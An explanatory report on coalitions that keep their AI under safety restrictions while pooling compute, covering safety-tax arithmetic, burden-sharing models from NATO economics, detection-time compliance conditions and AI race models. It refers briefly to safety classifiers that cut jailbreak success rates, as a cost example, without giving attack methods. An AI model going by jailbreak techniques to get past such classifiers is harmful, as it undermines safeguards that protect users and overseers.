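# Whether coalitions that restrict their AI can stop members from loosening the restrictions

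## What a coalition with restricted AI is, and how it can come apart

A coalition with restricted AI is a group of states or companies that agree to keep their own AI under safety restrictions and combine their computing power to stay ahead of rivals without such limits. The idea comes from the worry that very capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because their developers lose control of them. Restrictions can lower that risk, but they also make AI less capable or slow its development, so a developer that adopts them alone may fall behind less careful rivals. A group with enough computing power could accept these disadvantages and still lead.

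People in the industry describe the lone developer's problem similarly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled a country that leads by six months and then halts, and found that its rival catches up within twelve months. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) found that when one firm slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a rule binding everyone would bring. Gan took the main inputs from a published scenario and assumed others, so these results illustrate a mechanism and are not empirical estimates.

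### Compute, restrictions and the safety tax

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses to train and run AI models. A chip that is answering customers' questions cannot train a stronger model or run safety experiments at the same time. In Gan's scenario, a company going at full speed uses half of its compute to make models more capable and 5 percent to make them safer, leaving 45 percent for customers.

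Pooled compute is the stock of chips and data centres that coalition members share or place under common rules. Countries share chips when, for example, they train one model in a joint data centre. Common rules require less of members. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to the most advanced AI, proposes an agreement under which each country gathers its chips into clusters that it controls, and the other members verify what it does with them.

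Safety restrictions are limits that a developer places on how its AI is trained, what it may do and how people may use it, to reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), models of this class must be evaluated for whether they behave as intended before the company's own staff may use them. Unrestricted AI is AI built or run without such limits by an actor willing to take the risk.

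The safety tax is the share of capability or speed that a developer gives up by keeping its restrictions. Some authors call it the alignment tax; *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a burden of computation and time that slows development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures for its classifiers, small models that screen what users type and what Claude answers. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's rules. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, reports that in Anthropic's tests the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper presenting the system, calculates such overheads by counting the text each classifier reads and writes and pricing it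 at Anthropic's own rates. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer with an overhead of 23.7 percent can serve about 81 customers for every 100 it could have served without the classifiers, a tax of roughly 19 percent on that one use. Anthropic estimates an overhead of about 1 percent for the next generation of classifiers.

Restrictions can also delay a developer's work. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it to improve later ones. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports both measures, along with OpenAI's admission that its own pause in September had hurt it competitively.

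It is unclear how high the tax must be. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for using expensive, very safe systems only for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such a system costs ten times as much and handles 1 percent of the work, the total cost rises by only 9 percent. The saving depends on identifying the dangerous tasks beforehand, which may be the hard part. The tax can even disappear. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

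### Who the members might be

Members may be states, companies or both. In November 2026 six states, including Canada and France, and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the governments of the United States and China stayed out, as did Google and Meta, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises.

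The same month, the United States and nine partner countries signed a declaration on the supply chains behind AI. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes joint work against theft and smuggling of AI technology, but mentions no limit on the AI that the signatories themselves build. The kind of coalition this report considers needs both restrictions and pooled compute. The Paris group has no pooled compute, while the supply-chain group has much of the hardware but lacks the restrictions.

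Fuller designs exist on paper. One is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Another is MIRI's plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

### The arithmetic of staying ahead

Let *s* be the coalition's share of all the compute that the two sides hold between them, and *t* its safety tax, both as fractions of one. The unrestricted side holds 1 − *s* and pays no tax. If capability grows in proportion to compute, the coalition leads when

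*s*(1 − *t*) > 1 − *s*

which is the same as *s* > 1/(2 − *t*). Without any tax, just over half of the compute is enough. A tax of 0.3 raises the bar to about 0.59, and a tax of 0.5 raises it to two thirds. Whether any real group clears the bar depends on who joins; Anthropic, for one, holds that democracies have a substantial lead in compute.

In this example, a coalition has 0.70 of the world's compute and a tax of 0.3. The tax is illustrative, and is set above both of Anthropic's classifier figures because limits on training would add to them. One member holds 0.15 of the world's compute, and the table shows how much the outcome depends on what that member does.

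| What happens | Coalition's strength | Unrestricted side |
|---|---|---|
| Every member keeps the agreement | 0.70 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.30 |
| The member joins the unrestricted side | 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385 | 0.45 |
| The member turns neutral | 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385 | 0.30 |
| The member stays but drops its restrictions | 0.385 + 0.15 = 0.535 | 0.30 |
| The member stays restricted but supplies only 0.10 | 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455 | 0.30 |
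| All members together cut the tax to 0.1 | 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.30 |

How much a departing member hurts the coalition depends largely on whether it joins the rivals or becomes neutral. If it joins the rivals, the coalition loses its compute and the rivals gain it, free of the tax. In this example, a member with more than about 0.11 of the world's compute can end the coalition's lead by joining the rivals, but it would need more than 0.27 to do so by becoming neutral.

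The row in which the member stays and drops its restrictions is odd, because the coalition's measured strength rises from 0.49 to 0.535. This happens because the tax no longer reduces the member's 0.15. Anyone who judged members by what they add to the common strength would count this breach of the agreement as a contribution, and a heavier tax would make the apparent contribution larger.

### Why the arithmetic is crude

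The calculation depends on capability growing in proportion to compute, which it almost certainly doesn't. Jensen and colleagues, drawing on experiments with neural networks, model performance as a power of compute. In Gan's model, the pace of progress at a given level of capability grows with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace.

How much this matters depends on whether the tax falls on compute or on the finished system's capability. Suppose, for illustration, that strength is the square root of compute. If the restrictions use up chips, as monitoring does, the condition for leading stays the same, because taking square roots doesn't change which side is larger. But the ratio of the coalition's strength to its rival's falls from 1.63 to about 1.28. If the restrictions instead take 30 percent off what the finished system can do, the coalition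 with 0.70 of the compute barely leads, by 0.59 to 0.55, and the share of compute it needs to lead rises from 0.59 to 0.67. If the member with 0.15 then merely turned neutral, the coalition would trail by 0.52 to 0.55.

The simple formula also overstates the delay from cutting research compute. The world keeps building chips, so a developer that slows down has more of them by the time it reaches each later stage. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. A company that cuts research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute then takes 22.1 months to make the progress it would otherwise have made in 18, which is less than a quarter longer.

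A developer's progress also depends on more than compute. In the Gan model of two rival countries, 81 percent of the follower's progress at first comes from what leaks out of the leader's work. A coalition whose discoveries leak this way has a shorter lead than you would expect from its chips. MIRI adds that better algorithms outside a coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, although it expects this to take a country with few chips many years.

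The last simplification is that the formula adds up the members' shares, which makes sense if they work as one project. If five members with 0.14 each trained separate models, each would trail a single rival with 0.30, with or without the tax. The other side's 0.30 may also be split among several developers who do not trust one another. The formula is good enough to show the direction in which each event pushes, but the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

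### What a lead does for safety

A lead helps only if it makes a catastrophe less likely, and that depends on whose AI can cause one. Jensen and colleagues consider two cases. In one, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, so a restricted coalition that stays ahead has dealt with most of the problem. In the other, their base case, any developer can cause a disaster, and the world is safe only if none does. An unrestricted rival is then dangerous even while it trails, so the coalition has to use its lead to hold the rival back or to protect people from the rival's AI. MIRI takes this second view, holding that a single incautious project outside the agreement could cause a catastrophe however careful the members are.

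Jensen and colleagues find that, in both versions of the model, the probability of disaster falls close to zero if one developer alone has sufficiently cheap compute, because its competitors become practically unable to compete and it can spend freely on safety. A modest advantage may instead increase the risk. This is a reason for doubt about a coalition that leads by 0.49 to 0.30, a comfortable lead but far smaller than the overwhelming advantage in the model.

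### Four ways of coming apart

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the common criticism that international AI agreements would be unstable because participants could gain too much by defecting. But "defecting" covers several acts with quite different effects.

**Under-contribution**, the classic form of free-riding, is staying in the coalition while supplying less than the agreed share. It reduces the coalition's strength but leaves the restrictions in place. As the table shows, one member's shortfall rarely changes the outcome, but if every member supplied only two thirds of its share, the coalition in the example would lead by only 0.33 to 0.30. Under-contribution reduces safety only indirectly, by narrowing this lead.

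**Loosening** means that a member drops or weakens the agreed restrictions, openly or in secret. A member might do it to get ahead of its partners as well as the coalition's rivals. Loosening increases strength but reduces safety. In the version where every developer carries its own risk, the developers' chances of avoiding disaster are multiplied together, as in Jensen and colleagues' model. To use invented numbers, three developers who each have a 99 percent chance of avoiding disaster have a joint chance of about 97 percent, and if one of them slips to 90 percent, the joint chance drops to about 88 percent. The partners share the added danger whether or not they know about it. If they find out, the loosening may spread. MIRI expects that states may abandon compliance and join the race if they doubt they can stop another country's rush to build superintelligence.

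**Exit** is leaving the coalition, either to become neutral or to join a rival. MIRI compares its proposed agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals, and MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) concedes that such alliances last only as long as the threat that produced them. The coalition's loss of strength can be small or disastrous, depending on where the member's compute goes. Safety depends on whether the member keeps the restrictions after it leaves. A neutral country that starts building unrestricted AI with its 0.15 adds a danger that the strength table leaves out, and other members may secretly move forbidden research there. MIRI's agreement would therefore require a departing state to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its chip clusters.

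**Collective loosening** is a joint decision by the members to relax the restrictions for everyone. It gives the largest increase in strength in the table, to 0.63, and breaks no rules, but it raises the danger in all the members' projects at once. It is a failure when members relax the restrictions because a rival is gaining on them, without having made progress on the safety problems. Some joint relaxations are not failures. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two governments pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040, as the pause intended, after years of safety research.

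A member's exit can create that pressure. Once the member with 0.15 of the compute joins the unrestricted side, the remaining members hold 0.55 against 0.45, and they can regain the lead only by cutting their safety tax from 0.3 to below about 0.18.

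## Who pays for the shared compute

The earlier example assumed that the coalition's members had already handed over 0.70 of the world's compute. Chips are expensive, and a member that puts them to common use gives up the money or the AI models it could have made with them, so each member would rather the others paid. Economists have studied the same problem in military alliances, mostly NATO, since the 1960s, and their two main models make different predictions about who ends up paying.

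### Defence as a public good

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), the economists Olson and Zeckhauser sought to explain two complaints about NATO. The United States seemed to carry more than its share of the burden, and the alliance never raised the number of divisions its own members had declared necessary. Olson and Zeckhauser showed that both outcomes follow if every ally pursues its own interest. Some Americans had instead blamed their allies' lack of responsibility.

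They start from the idea that deterrence is a public good. A good is public if its suppliers can't keep others from enjoying it, if an extra beneficiary takes little away from the rest, or both. For example, once NATO is defending West Germany and France, defending Belgium costs almost nothing more.

Each ally decides what to spend on defense based on what the others spend. The others' forces act like extra income, because an ally that gets some protection for free can buy less of its own and spend the money on something else. So an ally usually does best by spending less when its partners spend more. Spending settles at the point where no ally would do better by changing its own spending, given what the others spend.

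Suppose there are three members, called Large, Medium and Small. *Q* is the total that they supply together and *q* is one member's own part of it, at a cost of 1 per unit. Each member values the result at

*a* · ln(*Q*) − *q*

where *a* is the weight it puts on the common good: 6 for Large, 3 for Medium and 1 for Small. Because of the logarithm, each further unit is worth less than the one before. One more unit is worth *a*/*Q* to a member, so it buys until *Q* equals its own *a*. If the others already supply that much, it buys nothing.

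Large therefore supplies 6 units. Another unit would then be worth 0.50 to Medium and about 0.17 to Small, but would cost either of them 1, so neither supplies any. Large pays the full cost but gets 60 percent of the benefit. Medium ends up better off than Large, with a net benefit of 5.4 compared with 4.8, because it pays nothing.

The total is also too low. At 6 units, another unit would be worth 1.67 to the three members combined but cost only 1. The efficient total is 10, where the combined value of another unit, 10/*Q*, equals its cost. Appeals to duty don't raise the total. If Medium supplied 2 units out of a sense of fairness, Large would cut back to 4, leaving the total at 6.

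The extreme result of a zero contribution comes from treating every unit of spending as equally painful. In Olson and Zeckhauser's fuller version, a country that has already given up a lot for defence becomes reluctant to give up more, so small allies pay something, though less than their proportionate share. They make one exception, for all-out war, in which allies may want so much defence that they don't cut back at all when their partners spend more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American strength was growing.

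The main proposed remedy is to split the cost of each additional unit in fixed percentages. If Large, Medium and Small pay 60, 30 and 10 percent of each unit, all three want the same total of 10 units. If Large still pays for the 6 units it would have bought anyway and the members split the cost of only the next 4, everyone gains. But if they split the cost of all 10, Medium and Small do worse than when they paid nothing, so they have no reason to agree. The right percentages depend on how much each member values the good, and a member that expects a bill will be tempted to understate that value.

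### When spending also brings private benefits

In this model, an ally's forces produce only common security. Olson and Zeckhauser knew that this was a simplification. For example, Portugal raised troops for a national aim, suppressing the independence movement in Angola, but doing so may also have strengthened NATO.

The economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors developed this point into the joint-product model, the main amendment to the theory. In this model, the same military spending produces several benefits. Some, such as deterrence of a nuclear attack, reach every ally, while others, such as disaster relief or an army guarding the country's own border, go mainly to the country that pays. The larger the share of the benefits that goes to the paying country, the more willing it is to pay, whatever its allies do.

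If each member in the example also gets a private benefit of ln(*q*) from its own spending, its first units become very valuable to it. Large then supplies 4.78, Medium 1.65 and Small 1.15, about 7.6 in all. This makes the burden much more even, with Large paying 63 percent of the cost, close to its 60 percent share of the common benefit. The alliance still supplies too little, because the efficient total has also risen, to 13.

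*Economics of Alliances* (Hartley and Sandler, 2001) reviews the research and links burden sharing to military doctrine, weapon technology, perceived threats and the make-up of the membership. Doctrine matters because a nuclear missile can deter attacks on all the allies at once, while a tank division on the German border does far more for Germany than for Portugal. Allies should therefore benefit more evenly from each other's military spending if the alliance relies on missiles than if it relies on tank divisions.

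### What NATO's members have paid

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their prediction with 1964 data on 14 NATO members. They ranked the members by the size of their economies and by the share of national product they spent on defence. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, and it was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With 1960 data, the correlation was 0.64.

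With so few countries, a single one can change the correlation a lot. When recalculated from the 1964 table without the United States, the correlation falls to 0.36, which is not statistically significant. Without Portugal, it rises to 0.73. Portugal was small and poor but spent 7.7 percent of its national product on defence, more than any ally except the United States. That is hard to explain if defence is purely a public good, but paying for its war in Angola would explain it.

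Olson and Zeckhauser also tested NATO's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, where the members had agreed to split costs by percentage. The correlation between national income and the share of it spent on this infrastructure was −0.54, so smaller members tended to pay relatively more. This fits the remedy of sharing the cost of each unit. But the facilities were in continental Europe, became the property of the host countries and earned them foreign currency. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that these private benefits may explain part of the result.

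Quotas alone seem less effective at getting smaller members to pay their share. Among 97 members of the United Nations in 1961, those with larger economies tended to pay more relative to their assessed contributions, with a correlation of 0.40.

The table below compares American defence spending with that of the other allies as a group. The 1964 row is calculated from Olson and Zeckhauser's data. The American figures for later years come from The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) and the German broadcaster DW. The other allies' figures for those years come from NATO (2026) and, for 2026, from *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian think tank.

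| Year | United States, % of GDP | Other allies together, % of GDP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 (national product) | 9.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 2014 | 3.71 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 3.19 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2026 (estimate) | about 3.2 | 2.53 | 1.3 |

NATO's defence burden was very uneven in 2014, and is now more even than it was in 1964. The United States still pays more than its share. In 2025 it had 52 percent of the allies' combined GDP and accounted for 60 percent of their defence spending, according to Airforce Technology (2026). Some of that spending is for American commitments in Asia and elsewhere, so it isn't all a contribution to NATO.

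The order of the individual countries has changed even more. According to ICDS, the allies spending the largest shares of GDP in 2026 are Lithuania (5.33 percent), Estonia (5.11), Latvia (4.92), Poland (4.68) and Greece (3.65), all ahead of the United States. Under a pure public-good model, Estonia should spend almost nothing, because the United States already buys at least as much total defence as Estonia could want, however frightened it is. The joint-product model fits these figures better, because Estonian forces protect Estonia first, and Estonia borders Russia.

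Private benefits may not explain the whole change, however. Spending by the European allies and Canada rose 33 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and a further 54 percent in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). Olson and Zeckhauser's wartime exception could also explain the later increase, as could growing American pressure. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies pledged to spend 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core defence and 1.5 percent for related needs such as protecting infrastructure. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said this would never have happened without pressure from President Trump, according to Agence Europe's *Allies commit to spending 5% of their GDP on defence by 2035*. Danger and American pressure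 increased together, so these figures can't separate their effects.

The pledge also has familiar weaknesses. Spain negotiated an exemption, and the allies will review the plan in 2029. Under the earlier target of 2 percent, ten allies filed figures for 2025 between 2.00 and 2.05 percent, DW reports. When NATO replaced spending plans with data on actual spending, three of the ten fell short, with Czechia at 1.86 percent, Slovenia at 1.57 and Albania at 1.48. A coalition that sets compute quotas should also expect members to report figures just above the minimum, and would do better to count working chips than announced data centres.

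### What a coalition can withhold from those who don't pay

Several things come out of a pool of compute, and only some of them are public goods.

| What the pool provides | Can the members withhold it from a non-payer? | Does one user leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | Yes | Yes |
| Access to a trained model | Yes | A little, since answering queries takes chips |
| Results of safety research | Until they leak or someone publishes them | No |
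| Deterrence of a rival | Mostly not | No |
| A lower risk of catastrophe | No | No |

The last row is why some researchers describe AI safety as a global public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues compare it to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Everyone benefits when a developer takes care, but the developer alone bears the cost, so companies and countries are likely to take less care than would be best for them collectively. A country that stays out of the coalition and buys no chips would still be safer if the coalition prevented a disaster.

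Chip time and model access are different because their owners can withhold them. If members receive them in proportion to what they pay in, contributing brings a private return and the joint-product model applies. How far a coalition can use such rewards to secure compliance is a question about side payments. Safety research is harder to handle. Withholding it from a non-payer gives that country a reason to contribute, but leaves its AI more dangerous to everyone, including those who paid. Sharing it has a drawback too, because some safety work also makes AI more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues point out.

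Chips earn their owners money, so members don't need a coalition to persuade them to buy, just as a country has its own reason to fund an army that protects it first. The world's stock of chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of measurement), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

But the private return goes to whoever controls the chip, and joining the coalition means giving up some of that control. A member that puts its chips in a joint data centre loses the whole return unless it gets access in exchange. Under common rules, where each member keeps its own chips, it loses only the part that the restrictions take away. The joint-product model therefore gives good reason to expect members to own plenty of compute, but much weaker reason to expect them to commit it to the coalition.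 It also suggests that common rules will attract larger contributions than a joint facility, whichever is safer.

### Who has the compute now

The newest estimate comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, published on 27 October 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, which used customs records to work out where AI chips ended up. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18 percent or so has gone to all other countries combined.

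*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier count based on known AI supercomputers instead of trade, puts the American share of the performance in its dataset at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. The two methods measure different things, so the lower trade-based figure of 10 percent doesn't show that China has fallen behind.

The Chinese share is the less certain of the two. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds because China discloses little about them. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly 3 percent of the world's stock. Even the upper figure would be about 7 percent of that stock, so it wouldn't change which country leads.

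The shares could change quickly, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. But they may not change much. In the scenario described in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, China has around 15 percent in 2031, Europe has 5 percent, and the rest of the world outside the United States has 11 percent, which leaves the United States with about 69 percent.

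### When one member owns most of the pool

Suppose every country except China joined the coalition. It would hold about 90 percent of the world's compute, four fifths of it American. By the simple formula for staying ahead, the coalition could bear a safety tax of up to 0.89 and still lead China. If all the other partners turned neutral, the United States alone could still bear a tax of 0.86, so the partners' compute makes hardly any difference to the lead.

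Olson and Zeckhauser's model predicts that small partners will contribute little, and in this case their free-riding would do little damage. But if the United States supplied only two thirds of its share, the pool would lose 24 percent of the world's compute, which is more than all the partners have. A coalition without the United States could not outpace an unrestricted American rival, since the rest of the world, including China, has only 28 percent. The six governments that backed the Paris call for AI safety hold some part of the 18 percent outside the United States and China.

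Smaller members can contribute in other ways. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes, so Taiwan matters far more to the coalition than its data centres suggest. A burden-sharing rule that counted only compute would leave out this contribution, as well as what a country contributes by refusing to sell chips or manufacturing equipment to the coalition's rivals.

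Blomquist and colleagues discuss the hopeful possibility that a great power gains enough from safety to provide it alone. Economists call such an actor a privileged group. In the example, Large is one because it buys 6 units without any help. But they warn that great powers acting without coordination may also set off more racing, because a rival can't easily tell whether a huge stock of American compute is meant to keep the world safe or to win the race.

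The member that pays most is also likely to want the most say. Olson and Zeckhauser expect some allies to supply extra forces in return for influence over policy. Allies that get the policy they want then value the alliance more and contribute more, while those that gave up control value it less and contribute less. In a compute coalition, the United States could end up writing the restrictions while its partners see less and less reason to contribute to a project they don't control. Shared command is one possible way to prevent this.

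The analysis so far treats the United States as a single member, but companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppose five companies replace Large in the example, each with a weight of 1.2 and each deciding for itself. None of them values the common good as much as Medium does, so Medium provides the entire total. That total falls from 6 to 3, while the efficient total is still 10.

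A coalition of companies would therefore have a much worse funding problem than the national figures suggest. A government can solve the domestic part by compelling contributions, as it does when it taxes citizens to pay for an army. Washington could, for instance, require each company to set aside a fixed share of its chips. Without a step like that, the 72 percent figure shows where the chips are but is little guide to what anyone would contribute.

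Large can supply the compute that Small fails to contribute, because their contributions add to the same total. But if any developer's AI can cause a catastrophe, extra care by Large doesn't compensate for a lapse by Small.

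## When a member gains by loosening its restrictions

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each landowner builds the dike along their own shore. Floodwater comes in over the lowest stretch, so the height of that stretch determines how well the whole island is protected. Hirshleifer called this protection a weakest-link good, because its level depends on the smallest contribution rather than the total. Safety restrictions are also a weakest-link good if any developer's AI can cause a catastrophe, whereas contributions of compute add up.

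In one respect, the island is better off than an alliance that shares the cost of tanks. A landowner who neglects the dike gets flooded too, so each landowner has good reason to maintain their part as long as the neighbours maintain theirs. Dropping a safety restriction is more tempting than neglecting a dike because it saves effort and also brings speed, customers and perhaps an advantage over the other members. A member gains by loosening if these benefits are larger than its own share of the added danger.

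### When a member complies

Suppose a coalition has five members, and a member that loosens its restrictions gains 3 units of benefit a month. Loosening also adds a 1 percent monthly risk of a catastrophe in which each of the five members would lose 100 units. The expected loss is therefore 1 unit a month for each member and 5 for the group. The member that loosens bears only its own share of that loss, so it comes out 2 ahead, while the group comes out 2 behind. This is true however many others have already loosened. If all five loosen, each gains 3 and has an expected loss of 5, which leaves each worse off than if none had.

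The coalition can threaten to expel a member it catches loosening its restrictions. Let *T* be the number of months the coalition takes to detect the loosening, *v* the monthly value of membership, and *w* the monthly value of the outside option, including anything the member could earn with unrestricted AI after leaving. Let *g* be the net monthly gain from loosening, here 2. The discount factor *d* is the value today of a benefit worth 1 next month, so *d* = 0.95 means the member values next month's benefits 5 percent less than this month's.

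A member that loosens collects *g* for *T* months and then loses *v* − *w* in every later month. Adding up both streams, discounting them and dropping a common factor gives the condition for compliance:

*d*ᵀ(*v* − *w*) ≥ (1 − *d*ᵀ)*g*

The left side is the threatened loss and the right side is the gain before detection. With *d* = 0.95 and *v* − *w* = 1, a member that expects detection after six months compares a loss of 0.74 with a gain of 0.53, and complies. If detection takes twelve months, the loss falls to 0.54 and the gain rises to 0.92, so the member loosens its restrictions. The member's choice changes at about 7.9 months. These numbers are invented, but they show how sensitive that choice is to the time detection takes.

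| Change from the base case | Longest detection time at which the member complies |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9 months |
| Loosening brings 5 a month instead of 3 | 4.4 months |
| Membership is worth only 0.5 more than leaving | 4.4 months |
| Membership is worth 2 more than leaving | 13.5 months |
| The member is less patient (*d* = 0.90) | 3.8 months |
| The member expects to lose 200 in a catastrophe | 13.5 months |

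When a rival is catching up, extra speed becomes more valuable, and membership may become less valuable if the coalition looks likely to lose. If loosening brings 5 and membership is worth only 0.5 more than leaving, the limit falls to 2.3 months. So a coalition that detects violations in six months could hold together for years and then fail, even though its inspections haven't gotten worse.

Better monitoring can shorten *T*, and side payments can raise *v* − *w*. The formula holds only if the other members carry out their threat, and doing so may not be in their interest. In the earlier compute example, the coalition would lose its lead if it expelled the member with 0.15 of the world's compute and that member then joined the unrestricted side.

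### A lead won before detection

The compliance condition assumes that the other members can still punish a member when they catch it loosening its restrictions. That may be false if a few months of unrestricted work can produce a decisive lead, meaning one so large that the others can no longer take anything away from the member.

In the case where detection takes six months, the member complies because it would lose 0.74 from punishment and gain only 0.53 from loosening its restrictions. If there is a chance *p* that the member is out of reach by then, its expected loss falls to (1 − *p*) × 0.74, and the threat fails once *p* exceeds about 0.28. That threshold counts only the escape from punishment. If the lead is also worth 5 a month more than membership, a chance of about 5 percent is enough to make the threat fail. If the lead takes three months to win and detection takes six, the member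 is out of reach before it is detected, so the severity of the punishment makes no difference.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly evaluates types of agreement between two blocs by how little they would increase the first defector's chance of winning the race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of detection time. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions' preparedness, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm advances at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means developing at full speed, while pacing, in the simplest case, means advancing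 together along the threshold.

Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. When the danger is low, the firms can't sustain pacing. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival won't. In between, both are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, if its rival will race regardless, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while. Two tied firms that pace together would earn 0.40 each.

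Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its newest models for a fixed time before releasing them. A firm that secretly goes to full speed builds a lead during this time and keeps it even if the rival races in response. For instance, if safety advances at half of full speed, a six-month delay gives the cheater a lead equal to three months of work at full speed.

In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough, and how short depends heavily on the danger. With the example values and a constant hazard, the middle range runs from a hazard of 0.5 to 1. Below 0.5 no delay is short enough, and above 1 pacing can survive any delay. At 0.9 the formula gives a longest tolerable delay of 0.61 in the model's unit of time, but at 0.6 it gives only 0.09. So a coalition whose members see the danger as moderate needs much faster detection than one whose members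 see it as high.

In the middle range, the firms keep pacing because both would race forever if either were caught breaking the agreement. This threat is believable because the punishment is the race itself, but carrying it out would expose everyone to the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Models of a race with one prize

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), has several teams compete once to build the first transformative AI, so no team can be punished later. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *e* for losing to a safe rival, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If there is a disaster,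 every team gets 0.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore accepts second place only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, it can choose 0.6. With no lead, safety falls to zero.

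Armstrong and his co-authors find that more teams, more enmity and more information can each increase the danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe the last result as an information hazard, because teams that know too much about a rival's progress skimp on safety. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who conclude that firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress. The results differ because a team in a single race can use information only to work out how careful it can be without losing, while a firm in a continuing relationship can also use it to respond to cheating. Members of a coalition therefore have good reason to show one another quickly that they are keeping the restrictions, but it is less clear that they should publish exactly how far ahead or behind each member is.

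In the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager discussed earlier, developers divide their spending between safety and performance. When developers are alike, more expensive compute makes them safer if and only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. In that case, a coalition that pools compute to make it cheaper for its members could weaken their safety efforts, unless the agreement fixes the restrictions. A later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examines how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. Roussel and colleagues report that their own result agrees with this model and Armstrong's that restraint becomes easier when coming first is worth less.

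*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that do well instead of calculating the best one. It simulates 100 developers who race in pairs for a prize. A careful developer moves at speed 1 and gives up a small part of its payoff in each round. A careless one moves at a higher speed *s*, but loses everything with probability *p* if it ignores safety throughout.

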